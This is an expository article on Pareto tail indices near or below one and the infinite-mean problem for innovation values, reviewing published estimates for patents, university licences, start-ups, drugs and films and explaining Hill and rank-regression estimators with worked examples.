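# Tail index estimates below one and the infinite-mean problem for the value of innovations

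## The tail index and when a mean exists

Most patents bring their owners little or nothing, and most start-ups never repay their investors, but a few of each earn many thousands of times the usual sum. Economists often describe the upper end of these values with a Pareto distribution, in which the tail index α sets how quickly large values become rare. The distribution has no finite mean when α is at or below one. Estimates of α for innovations are often near or below one. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list the financial returns from some technological innovations among their examples of an index below one.

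Most practical questions about innovation depend on a mean. A government estimating the value of a thousand more patents multiplies the average value by a thousand. An investor pricing a portfolio of start-ups does much the same, as does a forecaster who extrapolates AI progress from the average size of past algorithmic improvements. But if the underlying distribution has no finite mean, the average of past cases depends largely on which cases happened to be in the sample.

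### The Pareto distribution

Let X be the value of an innovation picked at random. The survival function, written P(X > x), is the share of cases worth more than x. For a Pareto distribution with smallest value m it has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above m.

Doubling x divides the share by 2^α, however large x is. With α = 1, twice as many patents exceed $1 million in value as exceed $2 million, and twice as many exceed $2 million as exceed $4 million. With α = 2, the ratio is four at each step. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) proves that only power laws keep the same ratio at every scale.

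Few data sets follow the formula down to the smallest values. Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, therefore say that a distribution has a Pareto tail if x^α times P(X > x) approaches a positive constant as x grows. The distribution can have any shape below some threshold. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) gives the example of a curve that is exponential up to a point and follows a power law with index 1.5 beyond it. Only the tail determines whether a mean exists, because values below any fixed threshold can add only a finite amount.

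### Why the mean diverges at α = 1

The mean is the sum of all possible values, each weighted by its probability density. Differentiating the survival function gives the Pareto density, αm^α x^(-α-1). Multiply by x, and add up the contributions from m to some cut-off B:

α m^α × ∫ x^(-α) dx, from m to B.

For any α other than one, this integral works out to

αm/(α-1) × [1 - (m/B)^(α-1)].

Now let B grow. If α is above one, the term (m/B)^(α-1) shrinks to zero and the mean is αm/(α-1). If α is below one, the exponent α-1 is negative, and the same expression reads

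αm/(1-α) × [(B/m)^(1-α) - 1],

which grows past any limit as B does. At α = 1 exactly, the integral of 1/x is a logarithm and the contribution up to B is m × ln(B/m). That grows slowly, but it never stops.

The mean is the sum of contributions from successive bands of values, each spanning a factor of ten. With α = 1.2, values between m and 10m contribute 2.2m, those between 10m and 100m contribute 1.4m, and the next band contributes 0.9m. Each band adds 63% of what the previous one added, and the total approaches 6m. With α = 1, every band adds 2.3m, so the total grows without limit. With α = 0.65, the first three bands add 2.3m, 5.2m and 11.5m, and each later band adds more than twice as much as the one before. Cases ten times larger are 10^α times rarer, and when α is below one, the increase in size outweighs the increase in rarity.

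Stachurski and Sargent give a second way to reach this result, using the fact that the mean of any nonnegative quantity equals the area under its survival function. For a Pareto distribution with α above one, the survival function equals one from zero to the minimum value m, which gives an area of m, and the area beyond m is m/(α-1). The total is again αm/(α-1). When α is at or below one, the area is infinite.

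The formula is also very sensitive to α just above one. The mean is 6m at α = 1.2, 21m at 1.05, and 101m at 1.01. An estimate of α slightly above one therefore leaves the mean very uncertain, even if the researcher can rule out all values below one.

A simple calculation can produce such a distribution. Chen and Wang point out that if U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. It is a Pareto variable with m = 1 and α = 1, because 1/U exceeds x exactly when U falls below 1/x. They also work with a wider class of power laws, in which a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm multiplies x^(-α). In that class, the mean is always infinite when α is below one, and can be finite or infinite when α = 1, depending on the factor.

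### Medians and other averages

The p-th moment of X is the mean of X^p, so the mean of X is its first moment. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) gives a short proof that the p-th moment is finite exactly when p is less than α, and that its value is then αm^p/(α-p). The variance depends on the second moment, so it is finite only when α is above two. A distribution with α between one and two has a mean, but the usual formulas for the error of a sample average do not apply because they assume a finite variance.

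Unlike the mean, the median is finite for every positive α. Solving (m/x)^α = 1/2 for x gives a median of 2^(1/α) times m. Every other percentile is also finite.

| Tail index α | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.90m | infinite | 5.0% (1 in 20) |
| 0.9 | 2.16m | infinite | 1.6% (1 in 63) |
| 1.2 | 1.78m | 6m | 0.40% (1 in 250) |
| 2 | 1.41m | 2m | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

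From the bottom row to the top, the median roughly doubles while the chance of a value above 100m rises five-hundredfold. The value of a typical patent alone is therefore barely enough to tell these four distributions apart.

### Infinite and undefined means

The gross value of a patent, a licence or a company cannot fall below zero, so the sum that defines its mean either converges or grows without limit. The mean is therefore either finite or infinite, never undefined. Writers on this subject often call the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution "undefined", but for these values they mean "infinite". Chen and Wang's example of an infinite mean is the Lévy distribution, which takes only positive values and has a tail index of 0.5.

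The Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-like curve with a tail index of one on each side, has no mean. Its positive half contributes plus infinity and its negative half minus infinity, and the two have no defined sum. Adding up contributions over a finite range and then widening the range can give a finite answer, but that answer depends on how the range widens. The range from -B to B gives zero for every B, while the range from -B to 2B gives a total that approaches 0.22 as B grows.

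Net values can be negative, since an innovation may cost more than it earns. If losses are limited, for example to the money an investor put in, they contribute only a finite amount and the mean remains infinite. The mean is undefined only if the losses also have an infinite mean.

Newman points out that any finite set of measurements still has a finite average under either condition. Because the mean diverges, however, that average varies very widely from one sample to another.

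### The log-log plot and the lognormal

Taking logarithms of the survival function turns the Pareto formula into a straight line:

log P(X > x) = α log m - α log x.

To plot the tail from data, an analyst sorts the values from largest to smallest, divides each value's rank by the number of cases, and plots the result against the value on logarithmic axes. A Pareto tail appears as a straight line with slope -α, so a slope shallower than -1 (α below 1) suggests an infinite mean.

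*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) describes this as probably "the most used and abused plot" for the purpose. Usually only the upper part of the data lies near a line, so someone has to decide where the line starts, and the far end, which matters most, depends on a handful of points. Reading a slope off a graph can mislead even when the distribution is Pareto. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted a straight line by least squares to their histogram on logarithmic axes. The line gave an index of 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. A formula based on the average logarithm of the values gave 1.500, with an error of 0.002. The Hill estimator, which researchers commonly apply to tails, uses the same idea.

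The most common alternative to the Pareto tail is the lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The quantity's median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ+σ²/2), so the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. At σ = 3 the distribution is extremely skewed, with a mean about 90 times the median, but the mean and all higher moments are finite for every σ.

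On a log-log plot, the lognormal's tail keeps getting steeper, but it can stay shallow until very large values. With σ = 3, the slope stays shallower than -1 until x reaches about 3,200 times the median, a level that only one case in 280 exceeds. Most of what an analyst could see in a sample of two hundred such cases would suggest an infinite mean, although the true mean is 90 times the median.

### One tail, three exponents

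Papers report different exponents for the tail, so published estimates can be compared only once it is clear which exponent each one uses. The tail index α is the exponent of the survival function. Many papers, particularly by physicists, report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and rare large events, uses a shape parameter ξ equal to 1/α. The mean is infinite when α is at most one, which is equivalent to a density exponent of at most two or a ξ of at least one.

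A reported exponent of 1.8 implies a finite mean if it is a tail index, but an infinite mean if it is a density exponent, which is one higher than the tail index. A ξ of 0.8 corresponds to a tail index of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the mean is finite. Newman's notation can add to the confusion because he writes α for the density exponent. His α of 1.83 for the peak intensity of solar flares corresponds to a tail index of 0.83, which agrees with Chen and Wang's figure of around 0.8.

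O'Neale and Hendy (2012), in *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation*, counted how many applications each applicant had filed at the European Patent Office, mostly between 1977 and 2007, and fitted a power law to the counts for each of 22 countries. Their exponents run from 1.66 for Japan to 2.37 for Poland. These are density exponents, because the fitted equation gives the probability of exactly x applications, and O'Neale and Hendy name two as the value below which the mean diverges. Subtracting one converts them to tail indices, and Stachurski and Sargent confirm that this conversion also holds for whole-number counts. The tail indices therefore run from 0.66 for Japan, which implies an infinite mean, to 1.37 for Poland. Mistaking the published exponents for tail indices would make the mean appear finite in all 22 countries.

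On that reading, ten of the 22 countries have a tail index below one, including the United States at 0.87, France at 0.89 and Germany at 0.97. Germany's standard error is 0.06, so its index could be above or below one, as could those of Canada and Finland. Japan's very low figure deserves little weight because its data fail O'Neale and Hendy's test of whether a power law fits, as do those of Austria, Switzerland and Israel. Among the countries that pass, the United States has the lowest index. When O'Neale and Hendy repeated the analysis on records that listed single applicants under several spellings of their names, the exponents typically shifted by 5% to 15%.

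O'Neale and Hendy also simulated a process that might produce such counts. At each step, either a new applicant arrives with one patent or an existing applicant gains another, with a probability proportional to the number it already holds. In the long run this yields a tail index of 1 + γ, where γ is the number of applicants divided by the number of patents. The index must be above one because the process fixes the average holding at a finite value, 1/γ. For Japan the formula gives 1.04, far above the fitted 0.66. The real counts are consistently heavier-tailed than the simulated ones, so either firms accumulate patents by some other process or a straight line wrongly describes some of these tails. The second explanation is plausible for Japan, given its failed test.

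O'Neale and Hendy's figures describe how many patents each applicant holds, not what those patents are worth, and the two acknowledge that individual patents differ enormously in value. Their distribution places a company that has filed ten thousand worthless applications near the top and an inventor whose only patent covers a best-selling drug at the bottom.

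## Published estimates for patents, licences, drugs and start-ups

Estimating a tail index for the value of innovations requires a monetary value for each innovation. Such figures are scarce, so researchers have made do with owners' survey answers, royalty payments, share prices and drug sales. Most of the published estimates below one come from *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000), which assembled eight data sets, seven of them new to economics.

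### Eight data sets

Scherer and colleagues ranked the cases in each data set from most to least valuable and fitted a straight line to log rank against log value by least squares, a method called rank regression. Their formula counts the cases worth V or more, so the slope gives the tail index directly. They fitted one line to all the cases and another to the right tail, for which they tried to use the most valuable quarter.

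| Data set | Cases | Share of value held by top tenth | Slope, all cases | Slope, right tail | Tail count (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.87 | 81 |
| US-origin patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Six universities, 1991 royalties | 350 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 153 |
| Six universities, 1992 royalties | 408 | 92% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 186 |
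| Six universities, 1993 royalties | 466 | 91.5% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 214 |
| Six universities, 1994 royalties | 411 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 233 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 136 |
| Start-ups (Horsley-Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 285 |
| Public offerings, 1995 value | 110 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 0.43 | 1.22 | 23 |
| Drugs of the 1980s | 66 | 48% | 0.41 | 1.36 | 17 |

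If a data set followed a Pareto distribution throughout, its slope over all cases and its tail slope would be equal. In every row the tail slope is steeper, because the plots bend downwards, and Scherer and colleagues judged that a lognormal fits most of the data sets best. Only the tail slope is relevant to whether the mean is finite. The slope over all cases mostly reflects how little the least valuable innovations are worth.

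The tail covers a different share of cases in each row. For some data sets, Scherer and colleagues had only the number of cases in each range of values, so they extended the tail down to the nearest boundary that included the top quarter. It covers 23% of the 1970s drugs, 43% of the Horsley-Keogh investments and 57% of the 1994 royalties. On a plot that bends downwards, a longer tail includes more of the flat part and gives a lower index. Some of the difference between rows may therefore come from the length of the tail.

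Ten of the twelve rows have a tail index below one. But four of those ten report annual payments to the same six universities on overlapping sets of patents, so they are not four independent findings. The index is below one in seven of the eight data sets.

### Patents

Both patent samples contain only patents that their owners thought worth keeping. German patent owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. Scherer and colleagues studied patents with application dates in 1977 whose owners paid every fee, a total of DM 16,075 per patent, until the patents expired in 1995. They obtained the values through surveys and interviews. Most of the patents that lapsed early had little value, so leaving them out should have little effect on the tail, but it also excludes any invention that earned a great deal for ten years and then became obsolete.

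The two groups come from the same patent office and year, but one index is twice the other. Patents worth ten times as much are 7.4 times rarer with an index of 0.87 and only 2.7 times rarer with 0.43. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of tail. For the German patents, Scherer and colleagues used only the 81 cases with detailed interview data, about the top tenth, while the tail of the US-origin patents covers 28% of the sample. They also had to guess the values of the most valuable US-origin patents, because the highest range had no upper end. They tried averages of $200 million and $250 million for that range, which is why the table gives those patents' share of value as 81% to 85%. These problems make the figure of 0.43, the lowest in the table, one of the least reliable.

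*The Value of European Patents*, a later survey of patents from several European countries, reports a mean of more than 3 million euros, a median of about a tenth of that, and a most common value of a few thousand euros. These figures do not determine a tail index. A lognormal with σ of about 2.1 would produce similar ones, since its mean would be about ten times its median and its most common value about a hundredth of the median, or roughly 3,000 euros here. A Pareto tail could still begin above the median, and the survey average would be finite even if the true mean were infinite.

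Share prices offer a much larger source of patent values. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman introduced the method in 2017, and Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, examined how well it works. It has four steps:

1. Measure how far a company's share price moves in the few days around the grant of a patent, after removing the movement of the market as a whole.
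2. Treat that movement as the sum of two parts, the value of the patent and the effect of unrelated news, and estimate the patent's part.
3. Multiply the result by the company's market value, and scale it up because investors had already expected the grant with some probability.
4. If the company received several patents that day, divide the total equally among them.

The second step needs an assumption about how patent values vary, and Kogan and his co-authors chose a normal distribution cut off at zero, which has a very thin tail. Arora and colleagues show that the resulting estimates have the right mean but too little spread, undervaluing the most valuable patents and overvaluing the least valuable. These errors are most harmful among the most valuable patents, which researchers use to estimate a tail index. Dividing the total equally among patents granted on the same day also hides any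 outlier among them.

In the third step, two patents that move their owners' share prices by the same percentage receive values in proportion to the sizes of those companies. Chen and Wang list company sizes among the quantities with a tail index near one. A power law fitted to stock-market patent values could therefore have an index near one because of company sizes, whatever the distribution of the patents themselves.

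### University licences

Royalties are actual payments, so they avoid the guesswork of a survey. The Harvard data cover all royalties from 1977 to 1995 on 118 "bundles", groups of related patents that the university licensed together. The data from six research universities cover royalties on 350 to 466 bundles in each year from 1991 to 1994. Neither dataset includes patents that no company wanted to license.

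The estimated index for the six universities' licences stays between 0.61 and 0.65 over the four years, further below one than the figures for start-ups. The concentration of royalties is consistent with these estimates. If 408 licences followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.65, the top tenth would typically hold about 93% of the total, close to the 92% in the table for 1992.

A royalty is only part of an invention's value, since the licensee keeps the rest. This would not affect the tail index if every licensee paid the same percentage, because multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the index unchanged. Timing is a more serious problem, because a single year's payments mix licences at the height of their sales with others whose products have not yet reached the market. Annual royalties could therefore be more unequal than lifetime royalties. Harvard's index, which comes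 from payments over as long as 18 years, is a little higher at 0.71, but with only 30 cases in the tail, the difference could easily be chance.

### Start-ups

The two venture-capital samples record the gain or loss on 1,053 investments that US venture firms made between 1969 and 1988. Venture Economics compiled one sample and Horsley Keogh Associates the other. The samples' tail indices, 0.97 and 0.90, are close enough to one that sampling error could explain why they fall below it.

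The Horsley-Keogh sample gives a further reason for doubt. If all 670 investments followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.90, the most successful tenth would typically hold at least three-quarters of the total value, but the table shows 59%. The largest gains therefore seem to be smaller than the fitted line predicts, which would mean that the tail gets steeper towards the top. The 59% may not be exact, because Scherer and colleagues filled gaps in data of this kind by assuming a lognormal distribution.

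#### How the index changes with age

Scherer and colleagues could follow values month by month for companies that had gone public. They began with 131 venture-backed high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, and found market prices for 110. They then calculated what $1,000 set aside for each company in January 1983 would have become by the end of 1995. By then, 52 of the 110 had survived, 23 had merged into other companies, and 35 had left the stock exchange, often through bankruptcy.

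The slopes were estimated from the survivors plus Microsoft, which the original search had missed. A $1,000 investment in Microsoft grew to $129,958, in Adobe to $77,565, in Concord Computing to $74,130 and in Amgen to $55,980. Those four companies accounted for 62% of the total value of the 53 companies.

The tail index for the top 13 companies fell as they aged, from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995. (The table gives 0.82 for 1995, and Scherer and colleagues do not explain the difference.) The same group of companies therefore appeared to have a finite mean when young and an infinite mean eight years later. With 13 cases in the tail, none of these figures is precise, but the slope over all the companies also fell, from 0.96 to 0.47. Such a fall would be expected if each company's value rises or falls by a random percentage every month, because the gaps between companies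 then widen with time. A tail index for start-ups therefore means little unless the researcher also gives their age.

#### Estimates from AngelList

The same pattern may explain an apparent contradiction in more recent work by Abe Othman of AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020), Othman fitted a power law to the profitable cases among 1,808 early investments and reported an exponent of about 2.3. He puts the limit for a finite mean at two, so this is a density exponent and the tail index is about 1.3. With that tail index, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite.

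Six months earlier, Othman had analysed several thousand AngelList deals in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019) and concluded that returns at the seed stage, the earliest round of outside funding, are far more extreme. In an interview, Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), he described them as an "unbounded mean power law", which means a tail index of at most one. He explained that start-ups grow fastest when they are young, and that seed investors have the longest time to benefit from that growth. According to Othman, the infinite mean appears only after a start-up is a little over five years old.

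The 2020 sample included every round before Series C, typically the third large round of funding, and some of the investments were only a year old. Many had not yet had time to produce extreme returns, so old seed investments could have a lower index than the whole sample's 1.3.

The lower figure also depends on which deals are counted. It applies to winning investments in what Othman calls credible deals, which he admitted in the interview were in practice the seed deals on AngelList that had won. Othman (2025) repeats the claim in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* but argues that, when start-ups are ranked from best to worst, even the winners below some point no longer have an infinite mean. The article uses new data on more than 6,000 seed financings from 2015 to 2021 to examine whether expensive deals do better than cheap ones, and it provides no new estimate of the index.

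AngelList earns money from people who invest through it, so it stands to gain if they follow Othman's advice to invest in as many credible deals as possible. Many of the returns in the 2020 study were unrealised. AngelList generally valued a company at the price of its latest funding round, which may differ greatly from what a buyer would eventually pay.

#### Other venture data

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), who work at the venture firm Moonfire Ventures, simulated returns in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* using a density exponent of 2.05, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.05. They chose this as a plausible value because it roughly matched their firm's own data and several published collections of returns, the largest with more than 27,000 investments. They did not formally estimate it or give an error for it.

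With the minimum return Farina and colleagues use, a tail index of 1.05 implies an average return of about seven times the money invested. More than two-thirds of that average comes from returns above 1,000 times, although they put the highest returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times. They therefore ran further simulations with a maximum return. They lowered the tail index to 0.85 to represent an unusually skilled investor, so a modest improvement in skill is enough to make the mean infinite in their model.

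Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, collected the most recent large data set, 26,522 cases from Crunchbase, a database of funding rounds. They had no company valuations, so they divided the money each start-up raised in one round by the money it had raised in the round before, and entered zero if three years passed without a new round. The average ratio was 1.78, and a few start-ups reached about ten. The distribution is heavy-tailed, but each ratio covers only one step in a company's life. The extreme returns in the other studies come from many such steps multiplied together, so we cannot tell from these data whether the index for the final value is below one.

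Knicker and colleagues mainly asked whether venture investors can pick winners. They replaced each investor's companies with random ones from the same year, region and industry, and the share of portfolios with very high returns did not change detectably. A single success can account for most of a portfolio's return, so an excellent record is weak evidence of skill.

### Drugs

New drugs are the exception in the table. Henry Grabowski and John Vernon estimated the lifetime profits of 98 drugs that reached the US market in the 1970s and 66 that reached it between 1980 and 1984. Scherer and colleagues found tail indices of 1.22 and 1.36 in these data. Both are above one, so the fitted means are finite.

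They suggest two reasons why drugs might differ. First, several patents often protect one drug, so the drug's value is already a sum of patent values. Second, Grabowski and Vernon estimated profits from sales by assuming the same profit margin for every drug. If the best-selling drugs have higher margins, true profits are more unequal than the estimates. For the index to fall from 1.22 to one, the margin would have to rise by about two-thirds with each tenfold increase in sales. That is possible only over a limited range of sales, because a margin cannot exceed 100%.

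Sornette's *Economy of Scales in R&D with Block-Busters* also uses data from Grabowski and Vernon and arrives at an index of about 2/3, which implies an infinite mean. He attributes the figure to his own unpublished analysis. Grabowski and Vernon had sorted the drugs by value into ten groups, so he had at most ten points to fit a line to.

Sornette attributes the disagreement to costs. He was interested in sales, whereas Scherer had subtracted the costs of production and marketing. Suppose sales follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and index α, and every drug has the same fixed cost C. The share of drugs with a profit above x is then

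P(profit > x) = (m/(x + C))^α.

On a log-log plot this curve is nearly flat where profits are small compared with C, and its slope approaches -α where they are large. Sornette concludes that the bend in Scherer's plots is not evidence against a power law for sales.

He is right that a fixed cost C would bend the plot, but it would also make the measured index too low. The slope at profit x is -α × x/(x + C), which is always shallower than -α. If sales had an index of 2/3, profits could not have a measured index of 1.22. If profits are a constant fraction of sales, as Scherer and colleagues describe, sales and profits have the same index.

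More likely, the two estimates cover different parts of the same bent curve. For the drugs of the 1970s, the slope is 0.43 over all cases and 1.22 over the top quarter, so a line through some intermediate range could easily have a slope of 2/3. The concentration of profits fits 1.22 better than 2/3. The top tenth of 98 drugs would typically hold about half of the total with an index of 1.22 and more than 80% with 2/3, and the actual share was 55%. Sornette's estimate is therefore weak evidence that drug profits have an infinite mean.

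### Films as a stand-in for research

In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber wanted to know how unequal the returns from basic research are, but found that most companies seem to keep no records of these returns. They used film revenues instead. Film studios, like research laboratories, pay for projects before anyone knows whether they will succeed, and in both cases success takes talent, money, technology and luck.

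Sornette and Zajdenweber estimated a tail index of 1.3 ± 0.1 for the worldwide cinema revenue of the 100 most successful films of 1993. *Jurassic Park* earned the most, $868 million, which was almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place. An index of 1.3 implies a ratio of about 35, while an index of 0.65, as for the university licences, implies about 1,200. For the 20 or so largest films of each year from 1977 to 1994, they used both rank regression and the Hill estimator and found an index of about 1.5 ± 0.3. When they divided revenue by budget for 20 films of 1993, the index was about 1.55.

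All of these figures imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. They are only a loose guide to research, because a film makes most of its cinema income within months and can sell only so many tickets, while an invention such as the transistor creates value for decades and in products its inventors never imagined. Sornette and Zajdenweber recognise this and suggest that the true index for research may be lower. They also tried popular music, where the index varied greatly with the measure used. The number of gold records per singer had an index of 1, but among the hundred most successful performers it was about 2.7.

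### What the researchers concluded

Scherer and colleagues wrote that in a pure Pareto distribution with a slope below one, the average of a sample does not converge as the sample grows, so an investor cannot count on reducing risk by adding more projects. They did not conclude that innovations have an infinite mean, and the lognormal that they preferred has a finite one. Two years earlier, in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1998) had found that some data sets were close to lognormal and others Paretian. He thought the question also mattered for the wider economy, which may fluctuate more if it depends on a few very large innovations.

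Sornette went further and assumed an index below one. He did not regard the infinite mean as a practical obstacle, because any finite number of drugs includes a largest one. But sales of the largest drug grow faster than the number of drugs, so a company with more drugs can expect higher typical sales per drug. He offered this as a possible reason for mergers between pharmaceutical companies. Othman similarly concluded that a seed investor should put money into every credible deal.

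In his 2020 article Othman also pointed out that an infinite mean, taken literally, would make any early-stage investment worth making at any price. He called this implication unsettling, but it does not follow from his estimate of 1.3 for early investments as a whole.

Chen and Wang include the returns from "some technological innovations" among their examples, relying on a 2007 paper by Silverberg and Verspagen. The qualifier "some" is needed because the tail index estimates for drugs and for the AngelList investments are above one.

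## How sample size and the choice of threshold affect the estimates

Whether a tail index of 0.9 is evidence of an infinite mean depends on how many cases are in the tail and where the researcher starts the tail. The tails in the table by Scherer and colleagues range from 13 to 285 cases. Researchers usually estimate the index with the Hill estimator or rank regression, which have different errors.

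### The Hill estimator

Let u be the threshold. If the tail is Pareto, the share of tail cases worth more than x is (u/x)^α. Writing t for the log distance ln(x/u) turns this into

P(ln(X/u) > t) = e^(-αt),

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average log distance above the threshold therefore estimates 1/α, and the Hill estimator is one over that average:

α = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + ... + ln(X_k/u)].

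Take ten invented licences, each worth more than a threshold of $100,000.

| Rank | Value ($ thousand) | Log distance above 100 | Log of rank | Log of rank minus ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.91 | 0.00 | -0.69 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 900 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 600 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 320 | 1.16 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 300 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 200 | 0.69 | 1.95 | 1.87 |
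| 8 | 180 | 0.59 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 120 | 0.18 | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.25 |

The log distances add up to 14.72, so their average is 1.47 and the estimate of α is 1/1.47 = 0.68.

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average of k log distances has a relative error of 1/√k. The standard error of the Hill estimate is therefore about α/√k, which is 0.21 here. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 0.26 to 1.10, but it assumes normally distributed errors, which is crude for ten cases. *Trimming the Hill estimator* (Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev, 2017) shows that the estimate of 1/α has an exact gamma distribution if the tail is Pareto. Using that distribution moves the interval to between 0.33 and 1.16. Both intervals include 1, so ten cases cannot show whether the mean is finite.

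Because the formula uses logarithms, one extreme value has a limited effect on the estimate. If the top licence were worth $50 million instead of $5 million, the average value of the ten would rise from $973,000 to $5.5 million, but the estimated index would only fall from 0.68 to 0.59. That fall still matters if the top value is a guess, as it was for the most valuable US-origin patents. Bhattacharya and his co-authors drop doubtful top values. To drop one, the analyst counts the next largest value twice and divides the total by k - 1. For the ten licences this gives 0.65, whatever the top licence is worth.

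### Rank regression

For the ten licences, the least-squares line of log rank against log value has a slope of -0.58. The rank-regression estimate of the index is therefore 0.58, noticeably lower than the Hill estimate.

Part of the gap comes from a known bias. Gabaix and Ioannides (2003) point out in *The Evolution of City Size Distributions* that the largest value in a Pareto sample tends to look too big for the line. In 5% of samples, the largest value is more than 20 times the second largest when α = 1, and more than 100 times when α = 0.65. Least squares flattens the line to bring it closer to that point, so the estimate of α is too low.

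In *RANK-1/2*, Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009) found a simple remedy: subtracting one half from each rank before taking the logarithm. The expected log value of the case with rank t depends on the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(t-1). Near the top, log(t) + 0.577 approximates this sum poorly. For the largest case, the sum is zero, but log(t) + 0.577 gives 0.58, while log(t - ½) + 0.577 gives -0.12.

With plain ranks, the estimate is too low by a fraction of about (ln k)²/(4k) when the tail has k cases, which is 8% for 50 cases. This matches Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations, where plain ranks gave an average estimate of 0.924 and corrected ranks gave 1.011 for a true index of 1 and 50 cases in the tail. For the ten licences, the correction raises the estimate from 0.58 to 0.72.

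The standard error also needs correcting. For the ten licences, ordinary regression software would give a standard error of 0.018 for the plain slope. The correct formula, α√(2/k), gives a standard error of 0.32 for the corrected slope and a confidence interval from 0.09 to 1.36.

Ordinary regression assumes that each point scatters around the line independently, and ranked data break this assumption. Each log value is the one below it plus a gap, so an unusually wide gap raises every value above it. The points then lie close to a line, but its slope may be wrong. In Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations with 50 cases, regressions on plain ranks gave an average standard error of 0.024, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.185.

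The same mistake can occur with real data. Gabaix and Ioannides fitted a line to the populations of 135 American metropolitan areas in 1991 and found a slope of 1.005 with an ordinary standard error of 0.010, which would make the index almost exactly one. Gabaix and Ibragimov applied the corrected method to the same data and obtained 1.050 with a standard error of 0.128, so the index could be anywhere between 0.80 and 1.30.

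Rank regression has an error √2 times that of the Hill estimator, so it needs twice as many cases for the same precision. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, note that forcing the line through the threshold point reduces the error to about α√(1.25/k) in large samples, which removes most of the extra error relative to the Hill estimator.

### Intervals for the published slopes

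The table by Scherer and colleagues lists slopes and tail counts but no standard errors. Applying α√(2/k) to those figures gives the approximate intervals below, which do not appear in their paper.

| Data set | Slope, right tail | Tail count (k) | Share of cases in tail | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 0.87 | 81 | 10% | 0.60 to 1.14 |
| US-origin patents | 0.43 | 63 | 28% | 0.28 to 0.58 |
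| Harvard licences | 0.71 | 30 | 25% | 0.35 to 1.07 |
| Six universities, 1994 | 0.65 | 233 | 57% | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 0.97 | 136 | 36% | 0.74 to 1.20 |
| Start-ups (Horsley-Keogh) | 0.90 | 285 | 43% | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| Public offerings, 1995 | 0.82 | 13 | 25% | 0.19 to 1.45 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 1.22 | 23 | 23% | 0.51 to 1.93 |
| Drugs of the 1980s | 1.36 | 17 | 26% | 0.45 to 2.27 |

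Only the intervals for the six universities and the US-origin patents lie wholly below one. The universities' intervals for 1991 to 1993 also end below 0.8. For German patents, Harvard licences and start-ups, the mean could be finite or infinite. Combining the two start-up samples, with more weight on the larger tail, gives an estimate of 0.92, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.04, which still does not rule out a finite mean.

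Only the estimates for public offerings are less certain than those for drugs. The intervals for drugs extend far below one, so drug profits could also have an infinite mean, and the apparent contrast between drugs and other innovations may be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of patents, because their intervals do not overlap. The different choice of tail and the guessed top values are more likely causes of that gap.

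All these intervals are rough. The formula assumes one point on the plot for each case, but some of the data sets give only counts for ranges of values. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Gabaix and Ibragimov simulated a series in which each value carried over half of the previous one. With 50 cases, the true spread of the estimates was 0.32, but the formula gave 0.24. Innovation values may be linked similarly, for instance when several patents protect one product. The true intervals would then be wider.

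The slopes are probably a little low, because Scherer and colleagues' formula uses plain ranks. Correcting this bias would raise the German estimate from 0.87 to about 0.93 and the first start-up estimate from 0.97 to just above one. The size of the correction is uncertain for grouped data, where the line does not pass through every top-ranked case, but an estimate of 0.97 is clearly not evidence for an index below one.

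### Where the tail begins

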